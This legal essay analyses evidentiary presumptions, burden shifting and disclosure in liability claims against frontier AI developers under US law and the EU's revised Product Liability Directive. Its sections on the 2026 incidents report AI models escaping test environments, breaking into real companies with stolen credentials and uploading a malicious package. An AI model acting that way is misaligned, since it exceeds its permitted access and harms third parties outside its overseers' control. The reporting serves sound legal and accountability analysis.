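# Evidentiary presumptions and burden shifting in claims against frontier AI developers

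## Who has to prove what when an AI model causes harm

In a civil lawsuit, the person who brings the claim normally has to prove it, and loses if they can't. Evidentiary presumptions and burden-shifting rules are exceptions to this rule. Under a presumption, a court takes one fact as true because the claimant has proved another that is usually easier to prove. Under a burden-shifting rule, the defendant has to disprove something the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

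Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) are obvious candidates for such rules. Each developer holds its model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), training records, test results, safeguards and logs. These materials, called the model internals below, often contain the proof, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Anthropic, Meta and Google made similar disclosures (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The US administration responded by arguing for developer liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Wright,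 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). The following week he ruled out any "liability shield" for the labs in an interview (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law covers agents acting on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should be liable for the damage. Several members of Congress have drafted bills to fill the gap.

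If lawsuits are to serve the purpose of regulation, claimants with valid claims must be able to win. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that accountability will depend on what the companies knew while developing the models and what guardrails existed, both of which are facts internal to the companies.

### What a claimant must prove

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. Its most general claim is negligence, which requires the claimant to prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the injury, and that the claimant suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers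 under existing US law.

Breach concerns the developer's conduct. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the violation of a protective statute as even stronger evidence. Causation is harder to prove. The claimant must link the injury, through the model's behaviour, to something the developer did or failed to do. Other companies may have modified or run the model along the way, and if a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

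In a products liability claim, the claimant has to prove a defect instead of a breach of duty. This means showing that the product was less safe than the law requires, however careful its maker was. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage. Lawyers often call this strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that it is a mixture, because some tests for defect are close to negligence, and that the mix varies from state to state. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled in the United States. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The European Union, by contrast, has included software in its revised Product Liability Directive.

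Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous.

Rules of evidence cannot fill every gap in this area of law. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that an agent will harm third parties. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and its model still went rogue, there was no breach, and the developer should be able to rebut a presumption of breach. Anyone who thinks the developer should pay anyway should argue directly for a different liability rule.

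### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on computers by itself) enters a hospital group's network and shuts it down for nine days. The shutdown delays one patient's operation, which leaves the patient with a lasting injury, and the group loses $400 million. Both sue the developer of the model they suspect. They have no model internals, but they do have network traces (records of the agent's activity on the group's systems) and the model's system card (the public document in which the developer describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards).

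The patient's claim is more conventional, because everyone has a general duty to take care not to injure other people or damage their property. The group has mostly lost money, and negligence law recognises a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan would extend that duty to cover agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person had done them, which would surely include breaking into a hospital's network. Until courts do so, the group has to show damage to its property or bring its claim within an existing exception. A presumption won't help it do this, because whether a duty exists is a question of law and presumptions concern facts.

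Products liability may also be unavailable, because it depends on a commercial sale or distribution. If the agent escaped from the developer's own tests, as happened in the 2026 incidents, both claimants would probably have to rely on negligence.

That leaves breach and causation, where the claimants' difficulties can be overstated. Once a suit is under way, a court can order each side to hand over evidence to the other, a process called disclosure (discovery in America). Ramakrishnan expects that someone injured by egregious model behaviour will usually find enough evidence of negligence this way to get to a jury. On this view, the problem arises earlier, because the expense and uncertainty of finding the evidence lower the settlement a claimant can expect and may deter the suit altogether. The argument is persuasive for the cases Ramakrishnan has in mind, such as a chatbot that encourages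 a child's suicide, where nobody doubts which model was involved. The hospital claimants are in a weaker position because they only suspect which model it was, and they must connect the agent to this developer before the developer's care becomes relevant.

### The two burdens

The usual standard of proof in a civil case is the preponderance of the evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction *1.6 Burden of Proof*, federal jurors in the western United States must decide whether the claim is "more probably true than not true", based on all of the evidence, whichever side presented it.

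"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court of a fact, and the party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence on a fact for the court to consider it. The burden of persuasion normally stays with one side throughout, but the burden of production can pass back and forth. Under section 550 of the California Evidence Code (2007), the burden of production starts with the party who has to prove the fact, then falls on whichever party would lose on that fact if no more evidence came in.

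A dispute over a Maryland boy's schooling shows how the burden of persuasion alone can decide a case. Brian Schaffer's parents wanted the school district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge thought the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and decided for the district. After a federal court put the burden on the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and decided for the parents. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, O'Connor (2005), writing for the US Supreme Court, put the burden back on the parents because the party seeking relief ordinarily bears it.

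O'Connor also remarked that very few cases end in a tie. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the disputed fact is true. A claimant who bears the burden wins when *p* is greater than 0.5; if the defendant bears it, the claimant wins when *p* is 0.5 or more. When there is evidence to weigh, moving the burden therefore changes the result only if *p* is exactly 0.5. But the party with the burden also loses when there is no evidence to weigh, which is the likelier danger in the hospital case. A developer that bears the burden has a strong reason to open its files, because it can't win by doing nothing and letting the claimants fail.

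The Schaffers made a version of this argument, saying it was unfair to make a party prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge" of its opponent. O'Connor called this their most plausible point but rejected it, partly because the principle has many exceptions and partly because Congress had already addressed the imbalance in information. Parents could review the school's records on their child, obtain an independent evaluation (at public expense, if they disagreed with the school's), and demand written reasons for the school's decision. A judge who follows *Schaffer* will therefore want to know what other information the claimant can get before shifting the burden. The hospital claimants can get much less than the Schaffers could, since they have only the developer's published description of the model and whatever disclosure yields.

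### Inference, presumption and burden shift

The law has three devices for a claimant in this position, and they differ in how far they bind the court.

An inference is a conclusion that the court may, but need not, draw from the evidence. An adverse inference is one drawn against a party because it failed to keep, produce or create evidence. If a developer cannot produce the logs from the week of the attack, jurors may conclude that the logs would have hurt its case, or they may accept that the logs were lost by accident.

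A rebuttable presumption binds the court until the opponent answers it. The California Evidence Code defines a presumption as an assumption of fact "that the law requires" to be made from another fact (the trigger), and contrasts it with an inference, which is only a reasonable deduction. If the claimant proves the trigger and the defendant offers nothing in response, the court must treat the presumed fact as established.

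Burden shifting moves the burden of persuasion on an issue from the claimant to the defendant. The court hears evidence from both sides as usual, without assuming that any particular fact is true, and if it still cannot decide, the defendant loses on that issue. The shift may apply from the start of the case or only once a trigger is met.

Ramakrishnan proposes either the mildest or the strongest of these devices for cases in which a model has plainly malfunctioned. The mildest would let the claimant reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could then find for either side. The strongest would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks that even the mildest would make breach substantially easier to prove.

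### What happens when the defendant answers

Presumptions are harder to place on this scale because lawyers have long disagreed about what happens to a presumption when the opponent offers evidence against it. Under the "bursting bubble" theory, associated with the late nineteenth-century Harvard evidence scholar James Bradley Thayer, the presumption disappears once the opponent produces evidence from which a reasonable jury could find the presumed fact untrue. The claimant must then prove the fact in the ordinary way. Edmund Morgan, writing in the 1930s, thought this gave presumptions too little effect. On his account, a presumption shifts the burden of persuasion once it is triggered, so the opponent has to persuade the court that the presumed fact is false.

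Congress had to choose between Thayer's and Morgan's views when it enacted *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the general rule for presumptions in federal civil cases. The drafting committee sided with Morgan. The House of Representatives preferred a compromise in which an answered presumption would stay in the case as evidence for the jury to weigh. The Senate committee thought this would confuse jurors, who would have to weigh as "evidence" something nobody had testified to, and noted that California had repealed a similar rule after "93 troublesome years". The Senate's version became law in 1975. It requires the party opposing a presumption to produce evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. Courts and commentators regard this as essentially Thayer's view, according to the textbook section *Federal Rule 301*, although Congress can still create Morgan presumptions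 in particular statutes.

In a jury trial, if the defendant has offered no contrary evidence, the judge may tell jurors that they may *presume* the other fact once they find the fact that triggers the presumption. If the defendant has offered contrary evidence, the judge may tell them only that they may *infer* it.

A defendant needs very little to remove a presumption of this kind. A Missouri halfway house demoted and then fired Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander, who proved enough to raise a presumption of racial discrimination. The employer said it had acted because of the number and seriousness of his rule violations. The trial judge did not believe this was the real reason, but ruled against Hicks because he had not proved that the real reason was race rather than a personal grudge. Scalia (1993), writing for the Supreme Court in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks*, agreed that disbelief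 of the employer did not entitle Hicks to win. Once an employer produces an explanation that would be a defence if true, the presumption "simply drops out of the picture", whether or not anyone believes the explanation. The court may still infer discrimination from a false explanation, but it does not have to.

This rule is weak when applied to an AI developer. One engineer's testimony that the containment measures met the industry's standard could defeat a presumption of breach. The claimants would gain something by having a witness to cross-examine, but they would still need the model internals to show that the witness was wrong.

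Could a legislature go further and make the developer disprove negligence? American states tried similar rules on railroads a century ago, with mixed results. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi statute under which an injury from a running train was enough to show negligence unless the railroad produced some contrary evidence. In 1929 it rejected a Georgia statute that made the railroad prove its own care. That case involved a collision at a crossing, and the Court saw no rational connection between the mere fact of a collision and anyone's negligence. The drafters of Rule 301 believed that a 1959 decision had removed the constitutional doubt. In that case a man had died of a gunshot wound, North Dakota law presumed an accident, and the Court had no difficulty making his life insurer prove suicide. O'Connor also quoted an earlier ruling that, outside criminal law, who bears the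 burden of persuasion is not normally a constitutional matter.

State legislatures matter more here than Congress, at least for now. Most tort claims arise under state law, and under Rule 302 state law also governs the effect of a presumption on those claims, even in federal court.

California uses both accounts and sorts presumptions between them by purpose. Under section 603 of the California Evidence Code, a presumption that exists only to make the particular case easier to decide affects the burden of producing evidence. Section 604 gives it Thayer's effect. The court assumes the fact until contrary evidence is introduced, then decides without regard to the presumption, though it may still draw any reasonable inference. A presumption that serves a wider public policy affects the burden of proof instead, and under section 606 the opponent has to disprove the presumed fact. Section 605's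 examples of such policies include the validity of marriage, the stability of property titles, and the security of people who entrust themselves or their property to the administration of others.

A presumption against AI developers could fall on either side of that line. If its only purpose is to make up for records the claimant cannot see, it looks like a section 603 presumption, and the engineer's testimony would be enough to remove it. If its purpose is to make developers more careful with models that could cause mass death, section 605 fits better, and the developer would have to prove that its precautions were adequate. A legislature that wants the second result should write it into the statute, because a court might well choose the first otherwise.

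## Finding out which facts the claimant cannot prove

Adverse inferences, presumptions and burden shifts make up for different kinds of missing proof. A legislature that picks one before checking what is missing may help claimants with a fact they could have proved anyway and leave them unable to prove another. Designing a rule therefore starts with listing the facts a claimant must prove, who holds the evidence for each, and how much of it an outsider can get.

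The hospital claimants have to show which model broke in, that it could do this kind of damage (general causation), that it did this particular damage (specific causation), and that its safeguards were inadequate. They will also want to show what the developer knew beforehand, because a company looks more careless if it ignored a danger it knew about.

| Fact | What would prove it | Who holds the evidence | What the claimants can get without a court order |
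|---|---|---|---|
| Which model broke in | Logs of the agent's run that match the hospital's traces in time, address and command | The developer, and any testing firm or customer that ran the agent | Their own traces; an incident report, if the developer publishes one |
| Whether it could do this | Results of hacking tests on the same version | The developer and outside testers | The system card; queries to the public model |
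| Whether it did | The full record of the run, read beside the hospital's logs | The developer for the agent's side, the hospital for the network's side | Their own logs and an expert's reading of them |
| Whether its safeguards were defective | Network settings, monitoring records, internal safety tests, the cost of better precautions | The developer and its contractors | The system card's description; the public model's response to test requests |
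| What the developer knew | Internal warnings, earlier incidents, unpublished test results | The developer | System cards and incident reports from before the attack |

The model's capability is the easiest of these facts to prove. Developers test their models for hacking skill before release and publish many of the results. The attack also may not have needed much skill. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the Claude models that entered three organisations' systems used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A presumption that a frontier model can break into a network would therefore save the hospital claimants little work.

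Queries to the public model have limited value as evidence. Anthropic ran the models in those incidents without the safeguards it adds on release, and one was an internal research model. If the hospital's expert asks the public model to attack a test network and it refuses, the expert learns very little about the version that may have attacked the hospital.

Proving which model was involved is much harder. The hospital's traces may suggest that an AI agent was at work, but they are unlikely to identify the model, and only someone with the agent's side of the record can match it to those traces. If the claimants have sued the wrong developer, complete disclosure will show only that its model was not involved.

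### Who discovered the 2026 break-ins

Anthropic found its incidents by searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the search two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and by the following day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. The models had been doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

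Outsiders caught part of one attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it. Anthropic later told PyPI about the incident behind the package.

Even Anthropic did not know everything in its own records. In September it reported a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. That search found no other cases as serious. A hospital's lawyers could not repeat such a search even if the developer gave them every file.

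Sometimes an outside tester also has the records. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident on 4 August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Claimants should therefore find out early who ran the test, since a testing firm or public body may hold a second copy of the evidence and have less reason to withhold it.

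A hospital would notice a nine-day shutdown, so unlike the victims Anthropic contacted, it would know without being told that it had been harmed. But it cannot count on the developer to contact it. Anthropic contacted those victims voluntarily, and a developer that expects a $400 million claim has much less reason to do so unless an incident-reporting law requires it.

### Chatbot users and strangers

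Relatives of chatbot users usually start with more evidence than other claimants, because the harmful exchange took place in the user's own account and the family can often read it.

Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents claimants against technology companies, announced three new suits against OpenAI on 16 October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by parents who say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping their daughter alive. Such a specific allegation suggests that the parents have seen the advice.

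A transcript establishes which product was involved and what output the user received. An expert can also use it to put the same questions to the public model and see whether the answers recur, though the developer may have changed the model since. The family still has to prove that the safeguards were defective, that the developer knew of the danger, and that the conversation contributed to the death. A rule designed for these cases could focus on defect and causation.

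Claimants who never used the model have no account or transcript. The hospital group at least has its network traces, but the patient whose operation was delayed has only what the hospital chooses or is ordered to share. A presumption that begins "once the claimant shows that the defendant's model caused the harm" requires these claimants to first prove the fact they are least able to prove.

### When claimants ask for the evidence

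Both kinds of claimant can ask a court to order disclosure, but they may have to justify the request with evidence they don't yet have. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) calls this a Catch-22 and traces it through 13 lawsuits and groups of related lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. Companies typically objected that the claimant did not need the material, or that producing it would reveal trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or cost too much.

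The clearest figures concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person's DNA is present in a mixed sample. Criminal defendants sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A California court thought that published descriptions of the method and existing expert evidence were enough without the code, although much of that evidence came from the program's own developer. A New Jersey court disagreed and ordered disclosure, relying partly on an audit of a comparable program, which had found an error that earlier studies missed. The auditors had that program's code only because another court had ordered its release.

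All three successful requests used arguments of this kind, so one way out of the circle is to rely on somebody else's disclosure. The hospital claimants could try citing Anthropic's account of how an open internet connection went unnoticed at one company as a reason to look at another company's network settings.

Getting the files may not be enough to prove a fact. Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies have and claimants lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Teachers in Houston challenged a program that scored their performance, and their expert was allowed to examine part of the code. The expert still could not reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on data about all the others. In a discrimination suit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, the claimants asked for data on who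 had applied and who had advanced. Workday said the data belonged to its customers, and the customers sent the claimants back to Workday. The hospital could have the same problem if a customer or testing firm ran the agent.

### A test for requests

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. The judge first compares what each side has under the seven headings. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

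The second step compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the claim. Let *B* be what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way, and let *R* be the company's expected loss from granting access, which depends on the size and likelihood of a possible loss. The request passes if its ratio *B*/*R* is at least as high as the baseline's.

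In the third step, the company may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing. The substitute must serve the claimant's purpose equally well and not lower the ratio. The company may also accept an adverse inference instead of opening its files.

Suppose the hospital's baseline is supervised access to the version of the agent that was running that week. Getting the equivalent elsewhere would cost $2 million (*B*), and the developer's expected loss is $400,000 (*R*), so the ratio is 5. If the hospital also asks for that week's logs, *B* might rise to $6 million and *R* to $1 million. The ratio is then 6, and the wider request passes.

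The third step is the most useful because it lets the parties negotiate something between all and nothing. The second step has two weaknesses for frontier models. First, *B* depends on replacement cost, and training a comparable model is so expensive that a model's weights score very highly even if they would prove little. Cen and colleagues expect requests for weights to fail, but their formula does not guarantee it. Second, *R* counts only the company's losses. If someone stole the weights of a model that can shut down hospitals, most of the damage would fall on other people.

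The first step is still partly circular, because a judge who asks whether the claimant could win with the developer's files has to guess what is in them. In the hospital's case, a sensible judge might first make a narrow order for logs that match the traces, then decide on further disclosure once it is clear whether this developer's model was involved.

### How often missing proof defeats a claim

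Cen and colleagues report that claims like these often fail or settle before trial, while the parties are disputing access, but their sample cannot show how often this happens. They began with cases they knew, a law school casebook, and news reports, then followed citations and searched with AI research tools. This method is good for finding out how companies resist disclosure, but it leaves out people who never sued because they had no evidence, suits that settled before anyone filed a motion, and companies that handed over the material without objecting.

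The results in the sample are also more mixed than the general claim suggests. At least five of the 13 entries had no final decision when the study appeared. Claimants in Houston, Idaho and Michigan won limits on the systems they challenged.

Only one entry is a negligence and products liability claim over a death, and none involves an agent that attacked a stranger. Tawainna Anderson sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous challenge that the app had recommended. She will have to show that the recommendation model's targeting drew her daughter in, which may depend on what the model was trained to maximise.

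An older European count comes closer to showing how often claimants fail for lack of proof. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985* (2018) examined the product liability regime that the revised directive is replacing. Lawyers working for the Commission's contractor found 798 claims in national courts between 2000 and 2016, and claimants won about 60% of them. Failure to prove the defect accounted for 32% of the rejections, and failure to link the defect to the damage accounted for another 21%. Together, these two reasons account for 169 rejected claims, or roughly one in five of the 798.

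Lack of proof was thus the most common reason claimants lost, though most claimants had enough. It probably stopped a larger share of all injured people, because those who expected to fail had little reason to sue. The data were also incomplete. For example, the French databases left out first-instance decisions, and most settlements were confidential or unlisted.

These figures are historical and mostly concern products such as medicines, vehicles and machinery. An expert can buy a second car of the same model and take it apart, but nobody outside the company can do that with a closed AI model. The researchers found only one case about lost data, a Bulgarian claim over a faulty hard disk. It failed because the claimant could not prove that the files had been on the disk before it broke. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), which accompanied the proposal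 for the new directive, lists the burden of proof among the old regime's shortcomings.

### Facts withheld and facts nobody knows

Disclosure helps only when somebody has the answer or a record that contains it. In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities challenged a program that had cut their care budgets. As Cen and colleagues recount, the court ordered nearly full access, and the state handed over the training data and the weight given to each variable. The claimants also wanted the results of accuracy and bias tests, but the state had never run any.

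It can be hard for claimants to tell whether a company never ran a test or is hiding the results. When the claimants in the Workday case asked for data from bias evaluations of the screening tool, Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The claimants pointed to a company fact sheet that described statistical testing for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. Cen and colleagues worry that rulings like this reward companies for not testing, since a test that was never run cannot produce damaging evidence.

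The remedy depends on why the claimant cannot prove the fact. If a developer has the logs and refuses to produce them, a court can order disclosure or draw an adverse inference. If the developer never ran an obvious test, the omission may be evidence of carelessness, and a court could order the test now if the same version of the model still exists. These remedies cannot establish some facts because nobody yet knows how to find them out.

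The reason a model acted as it did is often a fact of this last kind. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said about their own beliefs. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the PyPI run by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the evidence came from real systems.

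The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model's output then mentioned that possibility more often, but its behaviour did not significantly change. Only telling the model outright that it was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. It searched the model's training for the source of the bias but could not identify a single root cause. A victim who had sued in August and received every document Anthropic had would have found an explanation that Anthropic dropped a month later.

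Claimants can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different theory of the case. If the hospital group argues that the developer should have cut its test environment off from the internet, it doesn't need to know why the agent attacked. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If the group argues that careless training made the model reckless, it has to connect a training decision to the attack, and no court can order a developer to hand over an explanation it does not have. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would mean that the developer loses on that point if neither side can show what caused the attack. It might also give developers a reason to learn more about how training affects their models' behavior.

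## Presuming a defect from facts outsiders can show

Several legal systems let a court presume or infer a defect when a claimant can show that something went wrong inside a product but cannot find out what. The most detailed rules that apply to AI are in the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Under the directive, software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

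A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant still starts with the burden of proof, but Article 9 adds a right to disclosure, and Article 10 sets out when a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both.

### Which models and claimants the directive covers

The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market, or go into service there, after 9 December 2026. Earlier models stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Where no other safety law defines substantial modification, a change qualifies under the directive if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger or changes or increases an existing one. A developer that gives an old chatbot the ability to run commands on other people's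 computers could well meet both conditions.

Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, claimants cannot rely on Article 10 directly against a private developer, because directives bind states, not companies. They would need the court to interpret existing national law in line with Article 10. If the court cannot do so, they may have to sue the state for the loss its delay caused.

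The hospital group cannot use the directive to recover its $400 million, because only natural persons can claim and the directive doesn't cover the group's kinds of loss. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used professionally, and pure financial loss on its own. These exclusions cover the group's servers, records and lost income. If the group compensates the patient, national law may let it take over the patient's claim, but it needs another claim under national law to recover its own losses.

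The patient qualifies, provided the model was on the market. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never marketed the product or put it into service, which would protect a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test. The patient could reply that the definition of a manufacturer includes companies that build products for their own use, and that "putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU. This argument might work for a test in Paris but is much weaker for one in San Francisco.

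Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside the course of a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for anyone to use would normally be exempt. A company that charges for its model would not be, nor would one that takes users' personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The exemption is harder to apply to a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. The directive's preamble describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute, but many "open-weight" models come with restrictive licences and no training code. A manufacturer that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects.

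### Disclosure, and what follows a refusal

Suppose the hospital is in a member state where the new rules are in force, and the developer released the suspected model in Europe in January 2027.

Under Article 9, the patient can obtain relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" after presenting enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The patient could offer the hospital's network traces, the system card's account of the model's hacking skill, and the 2026 break-ins as evidence that agents carry out such attacks. The developer will respond that the traces fit three rival models equally well. The directive does not define plausibility. A court that required the patient to identify the model first would recreate the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues found in American cases.

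An order can require the defendant to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it holds, and the court can demand that it present the evidence in an understandable form if the cost is proportionate. For a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts, this could mean running the search itself and handing over the results. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or limiting who sees them and who attends hearings. The developer can also ask for the patient's evidence. National law governs evidence held by third parties, so the patient may need a different rule to obtain a testing firm's copy of the logs.

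If the developer fails to disclose what Article 9 requires, the court must presume that the product was defective. In many countries, courts are otherwise allowed, but not required, to draw a similar conclusion from a party's silence.

If the developer withholds its logs, the court presumes that its model was defective, but this doesn't establish that the model was the one that entered the hospital's network, which the patient also needs to show. Under Article 10, the court also presumes causation when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect". A court could stretch this second presumption to cover the model's identity, but if four developers all withheld their logs, the same reasoning would make each of their models the presumed cause of a single attack. An ordinary adverse inference about identity would be more sensible where national law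 allows one, since the directive leaves other sanctions for non-disclosure to the member states.

### Broken safety rules and obvious malfunctions

The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. According to the directive's preamble, this rule covers products that lack a logging function required by law. It therefore partly closes the loophole for developers that have no logs to disclose because they never kept any.

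The patient would probably turn to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The developer could argue that these duties protect society at large and are not product safety requirements meant to protect an individual patient. I find that unpersuasive for an attack on a hospital, but no court has settled the question. Proving the breach is the bigger obstacle, because the patient would need the developer's internal risk assessments unless a regulator had already found a violation. Recalls and similar interventions count as evidence but do not themselves trigger the presumption. A breach of the developer's own safety policy doesn't trigger it either, because the policy is voluntary.

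A claimant can also establish the presumption by showing that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that shuts down a hospital while working on an unrelated spreadsheet would probably qualify. It probably would not if a criminal had told it to shut down the hospital, because foreseeable use covers only "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

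The two agents could leave identical traces on the hospital's network. To show a malfunction, the patient needs to know what the user had asked the agent to do, and that information is in the developer's or customer's records. The obvious-malfunction route is therefore most useful after disclosure, or when the developer has already published an account of the incident.

### When proof is excessively difficult

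The fourth route was written most clearly with AI in mind. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving them. The directive's preamble cites as sources of complexity both machine learning and causal links that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the difficulty is excessive but need not prove it or explain which features of the system cause it. The developer can dispute that the difficulty is excessive.

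This presumption helps patients more in countries with a higher standard of proof. Courts do not use exact numbers, but suppose that a court normally requires a 90% probability of a defect and the patient's evidence establishes 65%. The patient would ordinarily lose, but if 65% is enough to make a defect "likely", the court must now presume the defect unless the developer rebuts the presumption. In Ireland, where the standard is just over 50%, the same evidence would be enough without any presumption. The presumption adds something there only if "likely" means less than "more probable than not".

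Presuming both a defect and causation could make a developer liable on a claim that is more likely false than true. If there is a 0.65 chance of a defect and, given a defect, a 0.65 chance that it caused the shutdown, the chance that both are true is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. The same problem arises in ordinary litigation, because courts usually consider each element separately, but requiring a probability of at least 0.9 for each element keeps the combined probability at or above 0.81.

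This route suits the patient's claim if the logs match the traces but nobody can explain why the agent attacked. The patient could use the system card, earlier incidents and an expert's tests to show that a fault in the model's training or safeguards was likely. The route seems less suited to identifying the model. If four models fit the traces equally well, each has a probability of 0.25, which would not ordinarily be called "likely".

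### The causal link and the developer's answer

For the patient's claim to succeed, the defect must have caused the shutdown, and the shutdown must have caused the injury. Whether the shutdown caused the injury is mostly a medical question, and the patient's doctors can give evidence on it without access to the model's internals.

For the first stage, the patient may be able to use the presumption of causation that applies when the damage is typically consistent with the defect. Courts are to judge this primarily by looking at similar cases. Few so far involve AI agents, although each published break-in adds one. The EU's highest court had already allowed judges to infer defect and causation from circumstantial evidence in a vaccine case, *W v Sanofi Pasteur*. The new directive requires judges to presume causation once the conditions are met.

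The developer could not reduce the patient's compensation by pointing out that the hospital used weak passwords, because a third party's act or omission does not lower the manufacturer's liability. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can lower it.

The developer can rebut any presumption in Article 10. The article does not specify how much evidence this takes, so the old disagreement between Thayer and Morgan could reappear in national courts. The preamble describes the excessive-difficulty route as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", which a developer could cite to argue that rebuttal should be easy. If it were, these presumptions would be as weak as those under America's Rule 301.

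A developer that fails to rebut the presumption of defect can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence for particular products if they justify doing so. Because the science of AI is immature, the patient can more easily show excessive difficulty, but the developer can also more easily argue that nobody could have found the problem. The defence requires that the defect was undiscoverable, so being unable to explain it is not enough. If better testing would have shown that the agent attacked real networks, the developer is liable even if the cause of that behaviour is still unknown.

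### The fault rules that Europe dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have been more useful to the hospital group because businesses as well as individuals could have used it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, as it saw no prospect of agreement.

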